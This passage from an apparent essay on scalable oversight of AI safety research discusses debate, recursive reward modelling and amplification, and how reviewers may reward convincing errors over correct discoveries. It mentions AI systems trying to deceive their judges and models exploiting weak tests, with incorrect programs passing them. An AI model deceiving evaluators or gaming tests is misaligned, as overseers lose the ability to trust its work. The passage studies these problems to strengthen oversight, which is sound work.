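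Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that research the safety of their successors. If people wrongly accept the conclusion that a successor is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Training also leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

Leike recognises some of these difficulties, saying that judging may be much harder when a system is trying to deceive the judge or when nobody can safely try out its work. He also accepts that people should discard an answer if the AI cannot give evidence for it, even though it may be right. This policy deliberately rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. That is sensible for computer code that someone can write in another way, but the loss is greater when the discarded answer is a discovery.

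### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot fully evaluate themselves. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges a crucial point. Recursive reward modelling gives the judge AI assistants that people have trained on easier tasks. Iterated amplification breaks a question into easier parts and trains a model on the combined answers.

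Leike reports that AI-written criticism helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found alone. Such criticism should help judges accept fewer wrong claims, but if they ask for it mainly when a conclusion surprises them, they could also reject more correct ones. Mahoney's referees noticed the impossible step in his paper mostly when they disliked its results.

Breaking up a question helps only if one of the parts exposes the mistaken assumption. For Shechtman's alloy, that part was the question of whether only a lattice could produce sharp diffraction spots. Most crystallographers in 1984 would have confidently said yes. An AI opponent in a debate might have challenged that answer by describing a quasiperiodic function, and a judge could then have checked the mathematics.

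Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still need expert judgement, and that existing methods do not combine correlated evidence properly. Ten studies that depend on the same false assumption can all mislead in the same way, just as judges who share a prior can.

### Where expert time does the most good

In the worked example, more verdicts of plausibility would only make the wrong order more certain. Suppose that the experts spend their time designing a test instead. Unprecedented correct answers pass it 90 per cent of the time and convincing errors 20 per cent, and an answer now earns a reward only if it passes and an expert approves it. If passing does not depend on how plausible the answer sounds, the rewards become

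unprecedented correct answer: 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%
convincing error: 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%

Training now favours the correct answer, although the experts' prior has not changed. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), where he describes simply having people think about a claim as a comparatively weak way to evaluate it.

Experts may not need to test every answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model learned from its own majority answers. Giving it correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate checker at every tenth step repaired most of the milder damage from false acceptances. In the "python" case, they had to use it at every second step to prevent collapse, and the model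 still kept using the word.

A model can also learn to exploit a test. In Wen and colleagues' study, incorrect programs passed the students' simple tests, so experts need to keep devising new tests, preferably ones that check different consequences of the claim.

Experts cannot test every claim, and plausibility is a reasonable guide to what to test first. But developers could leave untested claims out of training instead of giving them low scores, so that the model does not learn to treat "not yet tested" as "wrong".
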